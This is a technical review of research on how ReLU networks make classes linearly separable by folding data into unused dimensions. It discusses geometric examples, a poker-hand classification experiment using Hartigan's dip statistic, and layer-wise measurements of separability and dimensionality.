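Keup and Helias's main example is the "2d-egg", in which one class surrounds the other in a plane, like the white of a fried egg around the yolk. A network with one hidden layer of three units nearly solves it, correctly classifying 100 percent of the yolk and 96.8 percent of the white. Because the hidden layer has three dimensions and the data only two, the network can fold the data plane three times into a shape like the corner of a room. A flat cut can then separate the yolk from the white.

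A network built by hand shows why three units are nearly enough. Their weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, and their biases are zero, so all three folding edges pass through the centre of the egg. At a distance r from the centre, the activations sum to between 0.87r and r, depending on the direction. If the readout places its threshold at a sum of 1, the boundary is a regular hexagon around a yolk of radius 1. The readout then classifies the whole yolk correctly and misclassifies the white only in the hexagon's six corners. If the white extends to radius 2 and its points are evenly spread, its recall is 96.6 percent.

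This is close to the trained network's result, although Keup and Helias describe the network's boundary as a rounded triangle. A wider layer can make more folds and approximate the circle with a polygon of more sides. Keup and Helias estimate that an approximate solution for an egg in N dimensions needs only N + 1 hidden units.

In the hand-built network, the white crosses each folding edge on two opposite sides of the yolk, so some of its points have preactivations near zero and its histogram has no empty gap. With the same radii, the histogram peaks at −1 and 1 and falls to 58 percent of the peak height at zero. It is still bimodal, but the dip is much shallower than in the cluster example.

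### Shear and compression

Keup and Helias found two ways to increase separability without an unused dimension. They argue that both are much less efficient than folding.

The first uses shear, which slants the axes so that the folding edges of different units are no longer perpendicular. A network of seven layers with two units each can solve the 2d-egg this way. A point on the negative side of one folding edge moves in one direction, and a point on the negative side of both moves to the new origin. Each layer uses this difference to push a slice of the white aside. Most of the displaced points collect at the origin, and the next layer moves them further around. In the end, one straight line separates the white from the yolk.

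This takes 14 hidden units in seven layers, compared with three in one layer for folding. All seven layers have the same weights and biases, so a two-unit recurrent network can do the same by repeating one step. The method gets worse in three dimensions. Each layer can still push only one slice aside, so the slices have to follow a spiral around the yolk, like the peel of an orange.

Shear also has a limit. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) proves that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected part of a decision region is unbounded. A network of width two therefore cannot enclose the yolk in a bounded region. Its region for the yolk must extend to infinity through the white, and any points of the white in that channel are misclassified. On a finite sample, the channel may be narrow enough to contain few or no points. Keup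 and Helias relate this restriction to *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018), in which a network with six hidden layers of two units learned an unbounded boundary, while a network with one hidden layer of three units easily learned a bounded one.

The second alternative is compression, which can straighten a bend in the boundary between classes by merging points. Suppose the inputs fill a square with x and y between −1 and 1. Class A is everything above a boundary that runs along y = 0 on the left half and along y = x on the right half, so no straight line separates A from the rest. Two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, y + 2), are enough to make the classes linearly separable. The first unit squashes the left half of the square onto the line x = 0, which shrinks the horizontal part of the boundary to a point. The remaining boundary is straight,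 and the readout h₂ − h₁ > 2 picks out class A.

After compression, the layer can no longer distinguish inputs in the left half that have the same y, but this does not matter here because such inputs always share a class. A layer can apply compression once per unit, and later layers can repeat it, but Keup and Helias give limits on the shape of the resulting boundary. The boundary can turn by less than 90 degrees at any one bend and by less than 180 degrees in total in the same direction. Compression can therefore approximate a half-circle but not a full circle, and it cannot solve the 2d-egg.

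### Why narrow networks cannot separate linked rings

Keup and Helias support their claim about unused dimensions mostly with examples, but a later theorem proves part of it. In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (ICML, 2026), Ren and Lim consider two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space, each forming one class. They prove that no feed-forward ReLU network of width three can make the rings linearly separable, however many layers it has.

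The proof uses the linking number, an integer that counts how often one closed curve winds through another. It is 1 or −1 for two interlocked rings, depending on their orientation, and it cannot change while the curves deform without touching each other. If a plane separates two rings, each can shrink to a point on its own side, so their linking number is 0. A successful network would have to change the number from ±1 to 0 without letting the rings collide, because later layers cannot separate points that have merged. None of the operations in a layer can do this:

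- An affine map that keeps all three dimensions can only change the sign of the linking number.
- An affine map that loses a dimension makes the rings collide, just as the shadows of two interlocked rings on a wall always cross.
- A ReLU never reverses the order of two values. If every point slides in a straight line from its old position to its new one, points from different rings cannot meet on the way, so the linking number stays the same.

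The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh and any other continuous monotonic activation function. In the plane, it applies to a point inside a closed ring, which is the simplest form of the 2d-egg. A network of width two therefore cannot solve the 2d-egg exactly if the white forms a complete ring, which agrees with the result of Beise and colleagues.

Adding one unit per layer, for a width of four, lets a ReLU network separate the rings, which supports Keup and Helias's emphasis on unused dimensions. In a residual network, however, each layer adds its output to its input, so a layer can compute |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x), which decreases and then increases. Ren and Lim show that this function can unlink the rings without any extra width. The case for unused dimensions therefore applies to plain feed-forward networks but not to residual ones.

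Ren and Lim also trained networks of width three on thickened versions of the rings, with 30 random starting points for each depth. No plain ReLU network exceeded 92.8 percent accuracy on held-out points. With GELU, a smooth activation function that dips slightly before it rises, the best runs reached 100 percent at several depths, and the best residual networks reached 100 percent at every depth from three to eight layers. The average accuracy of the plain ReLU networks fell from 84.3 percent with three layers to 50.3 percent with 20. The theorem rules out perfect separation at any depth, so it does not explain this fall, which Ren and Lim attribute to the difficulty of training deep, narrow networks.

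### Other meanings of folding

In their conference slides, Ren and Lim write that a ReLU "only bends" and that the absolute value "folds", meaning that it maps x and −x to the same point. Keup and Helias use "fold" for a bend that does not merge points.

The meaning that involves merging is older. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) described each hidden layer as a folding operator that maps different regions of its input to the same output. For example, taking the absolute value of both coordinates folds the plane twice and lays its four quadrants on top of each other. ReLU units can do this in pairs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Any boundary that later layers form in the folded quadrant is mirrored across all four quadrants of the original plane.

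Montúfar and colleagues wanted to explain why depth helps. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each one. With two inputs, a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 211 regions. Repeated folding reuses the same boundaries, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. This benefit differs from exposing an inner class to a readout, and it does not predict a gap in any class histogram.

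Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a third definition of folding. They follow a straight line between two inputs and count the units whose on/off state differs from their state at the starting point. If the count ever decreases, the network has folded the space. A straight line crosses each folding edge of the first hidden layer at most once, so folds by this definition require at least two hidden layers. Keup and Helias's folds require only one, so a network with a single hidden layer can solve the 2d-egg by folding in their sense and still score zero on this measure.

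Keup and Helias also use their comparison with origami to suggest that an N-dimensional version of the fold-and-cut theorem might explain why wide ReLU networks can approximate any function. Demaine presents the theorem and its history in *The Fold-and-Cut Problem*. It states that any pattern of straight lines on a sheet of paper can be cut out by folding the sheet flat and making one straight cut. The pattern can include nonconvex shapes, several separate polygons, or polygons inside each other. In the network, the layers do the folding and the readout makes the cut.

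Keup and Helias have not proved this conjecture, and a network differs from a sheet of paper in several ways. A layer can stretch the data, whereas paper keeps its lengths when it folds. The creases in Demaine's construction can stop partway across the sheet, but each folding edge in the first hidden layer runs straight through the whole input space. Folding paper also requires the lines of the pattern to lie exactly on top of each other, which Keup and Helias expect a wide network can avoid. Older proofs show that sufficiently wide networks can approximate any function, so the conjecture is about how they do it.

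### Is bimodal tuning necessary?

Keup and Helias write that mixed selectivity and bimodal tuning "necessarily" accompany the creation of separability, and some of this can be proved. If the classes are not linearly separable in the input but are in the last hidden layer, at least one folding edge must pass through the data. Otherwise, every unit would be either always off or always in its linear range, and the network would be an affine map.

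Because the three clusters lie on a line, some unit must have one A cluster on each side of its folding edge. Otherwise every readout would change linearly from one A cluster to the other, and the readout at B could not be higher or lower than at both. That unit's histogram for A has two peaks, one on each side of zero, as predicted.

This no longer follows in more dimensions. The square with the bent boundary is a simple counterexample. If we add a third unit, h₃ = max(0, x + 2), the layer keeps all the information about x, so it folds the square without merging any points, and the same readout still separates the classes. Only h₁, whose preactivation is x, has a folding edge that crosses the data. If the inputs fill the square evenly, the histogram of x is flat for negative x in both classes, then falls for class A and rises for the other class, with no gap in either. The fold is useful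 because it straightens the boundary, which doesn't require class A to avoid the folding edge.

Even Keup and Helias's example loses its bimodal tuning in higher dimensions. A four-dimensional egg could have a ball of radius 1 as its yolk and a shell from radius 1.6 to radius 2 as its white, both evenly filled. Five hidden units can separate the two exactly if their biases are zero and their weight vectors have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron. The sum of their activations is then at most 1.23 for the yolk and at least 1.26 for the white. But a slice through the middle of the four-dimensional shell contains more of it than any other parallel slice, so the histogram for the white has a single peak at zero. Because the ball and the shell both look the same from every direction, no choice of weights and biases can give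 a unit in the first hidden layer a bimodal histogram for either class.

The claim about mixed selectivity is easier to defend, at least in the neuroscientists' sense of the term. The parallelogram argument proves that the last hidden layer must contain a unit with nonlinear mixed selectivity if the classes depend on the XOR of two independent variables. It does not cover tasks without this interaction, such as the clusters on a line.

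The claim that networks rely on folding rather than shear or compression has also not been proved. Keup and Helias acknowledge that they have not rigorously calculated the relative efficiency of these operations, and that a proof would need assumptions about realistic data that nobody can yet justify. They instead propose an experiment that trains networks whose weight matrices are all normal (they commute with their own transpose), which rules out shear but still allows folding. If these networks performed as well as unrestricted ones, shear would probably not be important.

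The argument also doesn't show that training has to put the folds in the right places. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) reports that random layers also tend to increase linear separability if they have more units than the data have dimensions. A network could therefore make classes separable with many randomly placed folds, few of which have their edge inside a gap.

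The prediction is most likely to hold for data that form discrete groups, such as the clusters on a line, but a bimodal histogram is also least informative for such data. Any unit with a nonzero weight on x has two peaks for class A, whether or not it folds anything, because its preactivations for the two A clusters differ. Training can only change where zero falls relative to the gap. Keup and Helias tested their prediction on playing cards, which also form discrete groups, so the size of the gaps alone would be weak evidence of useful folding. Stronger evidence would be zero falling inside the gap in more units after training than before.

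## Class histograms measured in a trained card-classifying network

Keup and Helias tested their prediction on a small network trained to recognise poker hands. This appears to be the only direct test. After training, many units had class histograms with two or more peaks, and silencing the units whose histograms departed most clearly from a single peak did the most damage. The evidence that the gaps between peaks lie where folding requires them is weaker, because playing cards take only a few values, which itself produces peaks, and because their statistic ignores the position of a gap.

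### Poker hands as a test case

The data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Poker Hand* (2006), which contains 1,025,010 hands of five cards. Ten whole numbers describe each hand, giving the suit (1 to 4) and rank (1 for ace to 13 for king) of each card in the order dealt. The classes run from 0, for a hand with nothing, to 9, for a royal flush. Classes 1 to 3 are one pair, two pairs and three of a kind. Class 4 is a straight, 5 a flush, 6 a full house, 7 four of a kind and 8 a straight flush.

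The task is suitable because a linear classifier given these ten numbers performs close to chance, so any success must come from the hidden layers. On many image data sets, a linear classifier already gets most answers right, which makes it harder to tell what the hidden layers contribute.

A small change to one hand shows why a linear classifier fails. Suppose four of the cards are a 7, a jack, a king and a 2 of mixed suits, and the fifth is a 6, a 7 or an 8. The hand is "one pair" with the 7 and "nothing" with the 6 or the 8. The classifier's score for "one pair" minus its score for "nothing" is a weighted sum, so it changes by the same amount from 6 to 7 as from 7 to 8. It therefore cannot be positive for the 7 and negative for both the 6 and the 8. The classes follow the same A, B, A pattern as the three clusters on a line, and this pattern recurs throughout the data.

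The rank or suit number of a single card doesn't help identify the class either, because the average rank is about 7 and the average suit about 2.5 in nearly every class. OpenML's page for the same data, *poker-hand* by Cattral and Oppacher (2015), lists results for several simple methods. A decision stump, which splits the hands on one number, and naive Bayes, which weighs the evidence from each number separately, both had an error rate of 0.5. Always answering "nothing" does equally well, because 50.12 percent of the hands are in that class. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar known hand, had an error rate of 0.51, so hands with similar numbers often belong to different classes.

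*Interpretable preference learning* (2018) reports a similar failure for a standard support vector machine, whose balanced accuracy in telling one type of hand from the rest was around 50 percent, or chance level. The paper's own rule-learning method did no better with its simplest features, except on flushes (59 percent), but reached 100 percent in every task at a higher feature level. The rules that define the classes are simple but involve combinations of cards.

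### A pair detector made of folds

It is possible to build by hand a layer that recognises pairs, and its class histograms show what the prediction means for cards. Let d be the first card's rank minus the second card's rank. Three ReLU units with preactivations d + 1, d and d − 1 respond as follows:

| d | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = max(0, d + 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
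| h₂ = max(0, d) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| h₃ = max(0, d − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum in the bottom row is 1 if the two cards have the same rank and 0 otherwise. There are ten ways to choose two cards out of five, so 30 units are enough to count the matches in a hand. The count is 0 for no matches, 1 for one pair, 2 for two pairs, 3 for three of a kind, 4 for a full house and 6 for four of a kind. A linear readout can tell these six classes apart by picking the one whose count is closest. Straights and flushes need additional units.

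In a "nothing" hand, no two cards match, so d is never 0. The values −1 and 1 each account for about 7.7 percent of these hands. In a one-pair hand, the first two cards form the pair 10 percent of the time, so the histogram has its tallest peak at 0, with about 6.9 percent of hands at each of −1 and 1. The folding edge of h₂ therefore lies in a gap in one class's histogram and at the peak of another's, as Keup and Helias predict. The edges of h₁ and h₃ lie at the borders of the same gap, and these units are just as necessary.

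A trained network may find a different solution, but this one shows that the prediction makes sense for cards and that useful gaps can be as narrow as one rank.

### The network and its performance

Keup and Helias trained a fully connected ReLU network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each, and 10 outputs. They repeated the training ten times with different starting weights, which reduces the chance that the result depends on one particular set.

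Their training data, about a million hands, covers only about 0.3 percent of the possible inputs, although they describe it as exhaustive. According to Wikipedia's *List of poker hands*, there are 2,598,960 distinct hands and 311,875,200 ways to deal them in order. The order matters here because it determines which number goes to which input. The gap does little harm to the experiment. The network has 12,210 weights and biases, far too few to memorise the labels of a million hands, so it must have learned some of the rules.

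The intact network reached a macro-averaged F1 score of 0.97. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of hands assigned to the class that belong to it) and recall (the share of the class's hands that the network classifies correctly). Macro-averaging gives every class the same weight, however rare it is. A network that assigned every hand to the class "nothing" would be right half the time but would have a macro-averaged F1 score of about 0.10.

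The average of 0.97 leaves out classes 5 (flush), 8 (straight flush) and 9 (royal flush), the only classes that depend on suits. The network failed on flushes but learned full houses and four of a kind, which are rarer, so rarity alone does not explain the failure. Flushes make up 0.197 percent of hands, compared with 0.144 percent for full houses and 0.024 percent for four of a kind, according to the card-game website Pagat.

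A more likely explanation is the way the data represent suits. Coding hearts, spades, diamonds and clubs as 1 to 4 gives them an order that has no meaning in poker. The suits of a spade flush are (2, 2, 2, 2, 2), halfway between the non-flushes (1, 2, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 2, 2, 2, 2), so the network has to separate the flush from non-flushes on both sides. If each card instead had a separate 0-or-1 input for each suit, one unit per suit would be enough to detect flushes. For example, max(0, number of hearts − 4) is 1 for a heart flush and 0 for every other hand. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Four Algorithms for Multi-Class Classification* (2010), Cattral, who donated the data, recommended treating suits as categories rather than numbers.

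The exclusion also makes the task simpler than it looks. A classifier that used the ranks perfectly but ignored all five suits would confuse flushes with "nothing" and straight flushes with straights, yet its average F1 score over the remaining seven classes would still be 0.999. The reported score is therefore evidence that the network learned to compare five ranks, but not that it used the suits.

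### The dip statistic

With 200 hidden units and up to ten classes, there are too many histograms to judge by eye, so Keup and Helias used Hartigan's dip statistic. It works on the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of values that are at most x. The dip is the largest vertical distance between F and the nearest cumulative distribution G that has a single peak:

dip = min over single-peaked G of ( max over x of |F(x) − G(x)| )

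The graph of G gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, and it can jump only at the peak itself.

Suppose that half of the values in a class are −1 and the other half are 1, as for the "same" class in the XOR network. F jumps by ½ at each value. Since G has only one peak, it can jump at no more than one of them. At the other, G is continuous and can at best pass through the middle of F's jump, ¼ from each end, so the dip is at least ¼. A uniform distribution between −2 and 2 passes through the middle of both jumps, so the dip is exactly ¼, the largest possible for any distribution.

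If the two groups are unequal, the dip is half the smaller group's share of the class. A unit that cleanly splits off a tenth of a class has a dip of only 0.05. Stretching or shifting the values doesn't change the dip.

The dip is easy to work out for several units from the examples so far:

| Unit | Class | Dip |
|---|---|---|
| XOR network, h₂ (folds the data) | "same" | 0.250 |
| XOR network, h₁ (folds nothing) | "same" | 0.250 |
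| Reads only the suit of the first card | any | 0.125 |
| Pair detector, all three units | nothing | 0.054 |
| Pair detector, all three units | one pair | 0.035 |
| Hand-built 2d-egg network, each unit | white of the egg | 0.023 |
| Any unit with a Gaussian histogram | any | 0 |

The two XOR units have the same dip, although only one of them has its folding edge inside the gap. Changing a unit's bias moves the folding edge relative to the data but leaves the dip unchanged, so a unit can have a large dip without folding anything. A unit with a small dip may still fold. The egg network's units are responsible for nearly all of its success, but their dip is less than a tenth of the maximum.

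The discreteness of the cards can also raise the dip. A unit that reads only the suit of the first card does not help identify any class the network learned, but its dip is more than twice that of the pair detector. The unit has only four possible preactivations, and each isolated spike counts as a departure from a smooth, single-peaked distribution. The same effect explains why the pair detector has a dip of 0.035 for one-pair hands, even though their histogram has a single highest point and no missing values around it. About two thirds of the dip for "nothing" hands could therefore come from discreteness rather than from the gap.

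### Histograms before and after training

Before training, the class histograms were close to Gaussian, as expected for a sum of many inputs with random weights. This holds even if each input takes only a few values, because the random weights spread the possible sums over many values.

After training, many histograms in both hidden layers had two or more peaks. Some oscillated, with a series of peaks that Keup and Helias attribute to the discrete data. They consider it more important that some classes peak near the folding edge while others do not. The pair detector has the same pattern, with "one pair" peaking at zero and "nothing" absent there. Such a unit also has mixed selectivity in Keup and Helias's sense.

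The published histograms cover all 200 hidden units, so readers can check that the examples in the main text are not isolated cases. However, the evidence that gaps tend to occur near zero comes from looking at these plots. The paper does not report how many units have zero inside a gap before and after training, which would test the prediction much more directly than the size of the dips does.

The dips were clearly larger in the trained networks than in the untrained ones. This rules out the simplest objection, that card data produce the same histograms in any network. Both sets received the same hands, so the difference must come from how training changed the weights.

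Training may have increased the dips for reasons other than creating useful gaps. It can also make a unit's histogram more jagged by concentrating its weights on a few inputs or by making several weights equal in size. A unit with weights of 1 and −1 on two ranks and 0 on everything else has at most 25 possible preactivations, while a unit with ten unrelated random weights has a different one for almost every hand. Comparing ranks requires weights that match in size, so training would probably increase the dips somewhat regardless of where the folding edges are.

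A control task could separate the two explanations. For example, the same network could learn whether the five ranks add up to more than 35, which is a linearly separable problem with the same discrete inputs. If the dips grew as much as they do for poker hands, they would not show that the network was making classes separable. If they stayed small, that would support Keup and Helias, although the new task would also need different weights. Keup and Helias compared their trained networks only with untrained ones.

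The rarest classes could also distort a comparison between units. OpenML's copy of the data contains only eight royal flushes. Eight distinct preactivations always have a dip of at least 1/16, or about 0.063, because F jumps by ⅛ at each of them and G can match only one jump. This is more than the pair detector's dip for "nothing" hands. Keup and Helias call a unit's dip large if it is large for at least one class, so including the rarest classes would make the selection of units partly random. Small class sizes would not explain the difference between trained and untrained networks, because the classes are equally small in both.

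Keup and Helias also found that the dimensionality of the data grew, as it must if the network folds the data into unused dimensions. On its own, this is a weak test. The first hidden layer's preactivations are weighted sums of ten inputs, so they have at most ten dimensions. Its activations can have up to 100, and even random weights will normally take them well above ten. The growth shows that the network bent the data and had room to fold it, but not that the bends were in useful places.

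### The angles did not identify the important units

Units with large dips tended to have axes at intermediate angles to the subspace that the data occupy, as the folding argument predicts, but the distribution of angles was no different for units with small dips.

Keup and Helias suggest that the layers were too narrow for the test to work, because random angles are also intermediate when there are few unused dimensions. They add that training may not remove folds in unused dimensions if the folds do not reduce separability, so a network can keep many that serve no purpose.

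Measurements of the first hidden layer support the first explanation. Its preactivations occupy a 10-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space. Whatever the weights are, the squared cosines of the 100 angles between the axes and such a subspace add up to 10, so their average is 0.1, which corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees. Training can make some angles larger only by making others smaller, unless the number of dimensions changes. With 10,000 units in the layer, the corresponding angle would be about 88 degrees, and a folding unit with a much smaller angle would stand out.

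In the second layer, all the angles were larger in the trained networks than in the untrained ones. Keup and Helias call this striking but do not explain it. By the same rule, larger angles overall would mean that the preactivations occupied fewer dimensions after training, which would leave more unused dimensions for the second layer's folds.

No angle was close to zero, and Keup and Helias conclude that this network did not create separability by shear alone. But in layers so much wider than the data, angles near zero are unlikely even with random weights, so their absence reflects the network's width more than what it learned. The experiment therefore does not show that training would favor folding over shear in a network where both are feasible.

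### Silencing units with large and small dips

To test whether the dips matter for the network's performance, Keup and Helias silenced ten units with large dips and, separately, ten units with small dips. Silencing the large-dip units lowered performance considerably from the intact score of 0.97, while silencing the small-dip units had only a small effect.

This is the experiment's strongest result because it comes from an intervention. If the dips were just a harmless by-product of discrete inputs, units with large dips should be no more important than the rest. The result also makes it unlikely that most of the large-dip units were responding to single suits, since silencing such units would do little harm to the seven classes that count towards the score.

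It is still unclear why the large-dip units are important. Keup and Helias did not report a control for outgoing weights, which determine how strongly a unit affects the next layer. Silencing a unit with large outgoing weights will usually do more damage, whatever the shape of its histogram. If training changes some units a lot and leaves others close to their random starting weights, the changed units would have larger dips and more influence on the output, while the others would have nearly Gaussian histograms and little influence. The dip would then mark units that training has changed, and many other properties that develop during training would mark them equally well.

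Even with matched outgoing weights, the test would not distinguish folding units from other essential units. For example, h₁ in the XOR network has a large dip and is essential, but it is not a folding unit.

Silencing a unit by setting its activation to zero removes the information it carries, but also shifts the average input to the next layer. If the unit's activation averages about 5, that input drops by about 5 times the outgoing weight. A unit can therefore seem important because its average activation is high. Replacing each activation with the unit's average would remove the information without changing the average input.

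The macro-averaged score also makes the size of the loss hard to interpret. Four of a kind occurs in about 240 of every million hands but contributes a seventh of the score. If silencing the large-dip units stopped the network recognising this class and left the others intact, the score would fall by about 0.14, although 99.98 percent of hands would be unaffected. Results for each class would show whether the silenced units contribute to the whole task or mainly to its rarest classes.

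A more specific experiment would compare two groups of units with the same outgoing weights, average activations and dip sizes, where zero lies inside the gap for one group and outside it for the other. Keup and Helias's theory predicts that moving the folding edge out of the gap would do more damage than an equally large shift that keeps it inside. Changing a unit's bias could test this without removing the unit, if the next layer's biases were adjusted to compensate for the change in average activation.

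### Scale, replication and peer review

Keup and Helias call the experiment an initial validation and acknowledge its small scale. They write that the discrete data make bimodal tuning harder to analyse, and that extending the theory to convolutional networks would allow tests on large image classifiers. The network's two hidden layers are also too few to test the predicted rise and later fall of bimodal tuning with depth.

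Images would be a better test in one respect, because their pixel values are much closer to continuous, so isolated spikes would contribute little to the dip. Subgroups within a class, such as handwritten sevens with and without a crossbar, could still produce several peaks without any folding. A comparison with untrained networks would still be essential.

No one appears to have repeated the measurements on images or language. Lewandowski and colleagues, who cite Keup and Helias, studied folding in networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They used their own measure of folding and did not examine class histograms, so they did not test the prediction of bimodal tuning. *The Space Between* (2025) builds on their measure to study symmetries and how well networks generalise. It credits them with the first measure of folding in ReLU networks, which is fair, since the dip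 describes the shape of a histogram and does not measure folds.

Keup and Helias's paper also appears to have no peer-reviewed version. For now, the direct evidence for bimodal tuning in trained networks is one preprint covering one task and one small architecture.

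## Separability, dimensionality and folding measured across layers

In trained image classifiers, linear separability tends to increase up to the last layers, while the dimensionality of each class rises in the early or middle layers and then falls. Keup and Helias predict that bimodal tuning follows dimensionality, but there is little evidence on this.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer while keeping the network's weights fixed. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) gives the standard form as Wx + b, where x is the layer's activations. The probe's accuracy on held-out examples measures how linearly separable the classes are in that layer.

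The probe has to be linear for its accuracy to be evidence about the network. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trains a separate probe at every layer to detect errors, points out that a nonlinear classifier could succeed by learning complex boundaries. Such a classifier could fold the data itself, so high accuracy would not show that the network had done so.

Alain and Bengio proposed using probes to track separability through a network. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) applies them to ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. With 300 classes, probe accuracy peaked only at the end of the network, after layer 151.

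In language models, probes often reach their ceiling much earlier. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an AUROC near 1.0 in most layers of four models. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) On one of the two sets of maths problems, the AUROC was high almost from the first layers.

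*RAPTOR* (2026) tested six text data sets on 28 layers each. A linear classifier made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers for one data set to all 28 for another. This is a weak form of separability, because a classifier can usually fit even random labels when a layer has more dimensions than there are training examples. Only held-out accuracy shows that the separation extends to new inputs.

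*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained probes for 164 concepts on one layer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Median accuracy was 0.653 in the untrained network and 0.998 at the first checkpoint after training began. It then stayed at about that level, so accuracy could not be used to rank the model's 24 layers or 61 checkpoints. But the probe's margin, a continuous measure of how clearly it separates two groups, rose from 13.8 early in training to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8.

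Probe accuracy can therefore show where separability arises only if the task is hard enough that probes fail on the early layers. ResNet152's 300 classes meet this condition, but many concepts that researchers probe for in language models do not.

### Dimensionality expands and then shrinks

Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, measured dimensionality across the layers of two image classifiers. One was trained to recognise clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and the other, a residual network, ten kinds of objects and animals (CIFAR-10).

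The researchers measured intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions in which one can move within the data. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimensionality of 2, although it takes three coordinates to locate its points. They used two estimates, one based on distances between nearest neighbours and the other on shortest paths through a network of neighbouring points. They applied both to each class separately and averaged the results.

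The classes had on the order of ten dimensions, in layers with thousands of units. Dimensionality rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. ReLUs raised dimensionality by an average factor of 1.16, with a spread of 0.19. Most of the reduction came from the weight matrices.

Part of the expansion was present before training. In the untrained residual network, the local estimate rose almost steadily from layer to layer. Training raised it slightly in the early layers and lowered it considerably in the last ones, so the compression came mainly from learning. The global estimate was an exception because training raised it in every layer, though it still rose and then fell with depth.

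Recanatesi and colleagues explain the compression by the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small batch of examples at a time. They model it by adding random noise of size σ to each output weight. For a single output with target y, weights wⱼ and hidden activations hⱼ, the average squared error is then

(y − Σ wⱼhⱼ)² + σ² Σ hⱼ²

The second term penalises all hidden activity, including activity in directions that don't affect the readout. Removing that activity lowers the penalty without harming task performance. Adding noise to the weights of a seven-layer network during training strengthened compression, as the model predicts. Doubling the number of units in each layer of the clothing classifier hardly changed the dimensionality.

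Keup and Helias cite these measurements in support of their prediction, but the prediction concerns a different kind of dimensionality. Folding a flat sheet into a third dimension raises its linear dimensionality from 2 to 3 but leaves its intrinsic dimensionality at 2. Keup and Helias measured linear dimensionality in their poker network, using principal component analysis on all classes together. Recanatesi and colleagues chose nonlinear estimates because linear ones are affected by this kind of bending.

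A layer of ReLU units cannot raise true intrinsic dimensionality, because it never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor. The measured rise probably occurs because the early layers amplify variations that were previously too small to affect the estimates. The layer where measured intrinsic dimensionality peaks therefore may not be the one with the most folds.

### Classes become easier to separate as they shrink

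*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) directly connected dimensionality to separability. An object manifold is the set of a layer's responses to all images of one object. Suppose a layer of N units represents P objects, each randomly assigned one of two labels. The layer's classification capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a hyperplane can separate the two groups with high probability.

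Capacity is at most 2, which a layer reaches if each manifold is a single point. If each manifold consists of M unrelated points, the capacity falls to 2/M, because the hyperplane has to place all M points on the correct side. If each manifold extends without limit in D randomly oriented dimensions, the capacity is 1/(D + ½). A layer of 4,096 units could then separate about 51 manifolds of 80 dimensions each, or about 200 of 20 dimensions.

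In AlexNet, a convolutional image classifier, capacity rose from the level of random points at the pixel layer to about ten times that level in the last layers, with most of the increase near the end. Over the same depth, the mean dimensionality of the manifolds fell from above 80 to about 20, though it rose in the intermediate layers. Their radius relative to the distance between them fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. A deeper network, VGG-16, had a similar pattern. With random weights, capacity hardly improved, so the increase in separability depends on training.

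To find out what caused the increase, Cohen and colleagues replaced the manifolds with balls of the same dimensionality but kept the radius at its value in the pixels. The capacity of these balls ranged from 90 percent of the actual capacity in the early layers to 55 percent in the last ones. Changing only the radius had little effect. Separability therefore improved mainly because each class came to occupy fewer dimensions.

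The dimensionality of a single class and that of the whole data set have opposite effects on separability. Spreading the classes over more dimensions gives a readout more ways to group them, which fits the account of folding, in which extra dimensions create separability. Spreading out the members of one class, however, forces the readout to satisfy more constraints. *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) includes both effects. It lists the dimensionality of each manifold, its radius and the correlations between manifolds as factors that jointly determine separability, and adds that separation becomes more likely as the number of available feature dimensions grows.

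Cohen and colleagues found that ReLUs usually increased the dimensionality of the manifolds, which makes them harder to separate, but reduced their radius and the correlations between their centres, which makes them easier to separate. Blocks of operations, such as convolution, ReLU and pooling, had more consistent effects than the individual steps.

### The predicted rise and fall of bimodal tuning

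Keup and Helias call three supplementary figures "a first validation" of their prediction that bimodal tuning peaks in the layer with the highest dimensionality and then declines.

The network that separates three clusters on a line is a small example. Its first hidden layer has two units, h₁ = max(0, x + 3) and h₂ = max(0, x). A second hidden layer with one unit, g = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂ − 2), can then detect class B. The table assumes clusters of equal size.

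| Stage | Best linear accuracy | Linear dimensionality | Class A histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preactivations of h₁ and h₂ | 67% | 1 | Two peaks for each unit |
| Activations of h₁ and h₂ | 100% | 2 | Two peaks for each unit |
| Preactivation of g | 100% | 1 | One peak |

Dimensionality rises and then falls across the layers, and bimodal tuning disappears when it falls. Separability stays at 100 percent because the second layer brings the two A clusters together rather than putting them back on a line with B between them. Bimodal tuning already appears in the first layer's preactivations, before the classes become separable. Anyone comparing layers therefore has to state whether they measured each quantity before or after the ReLU.

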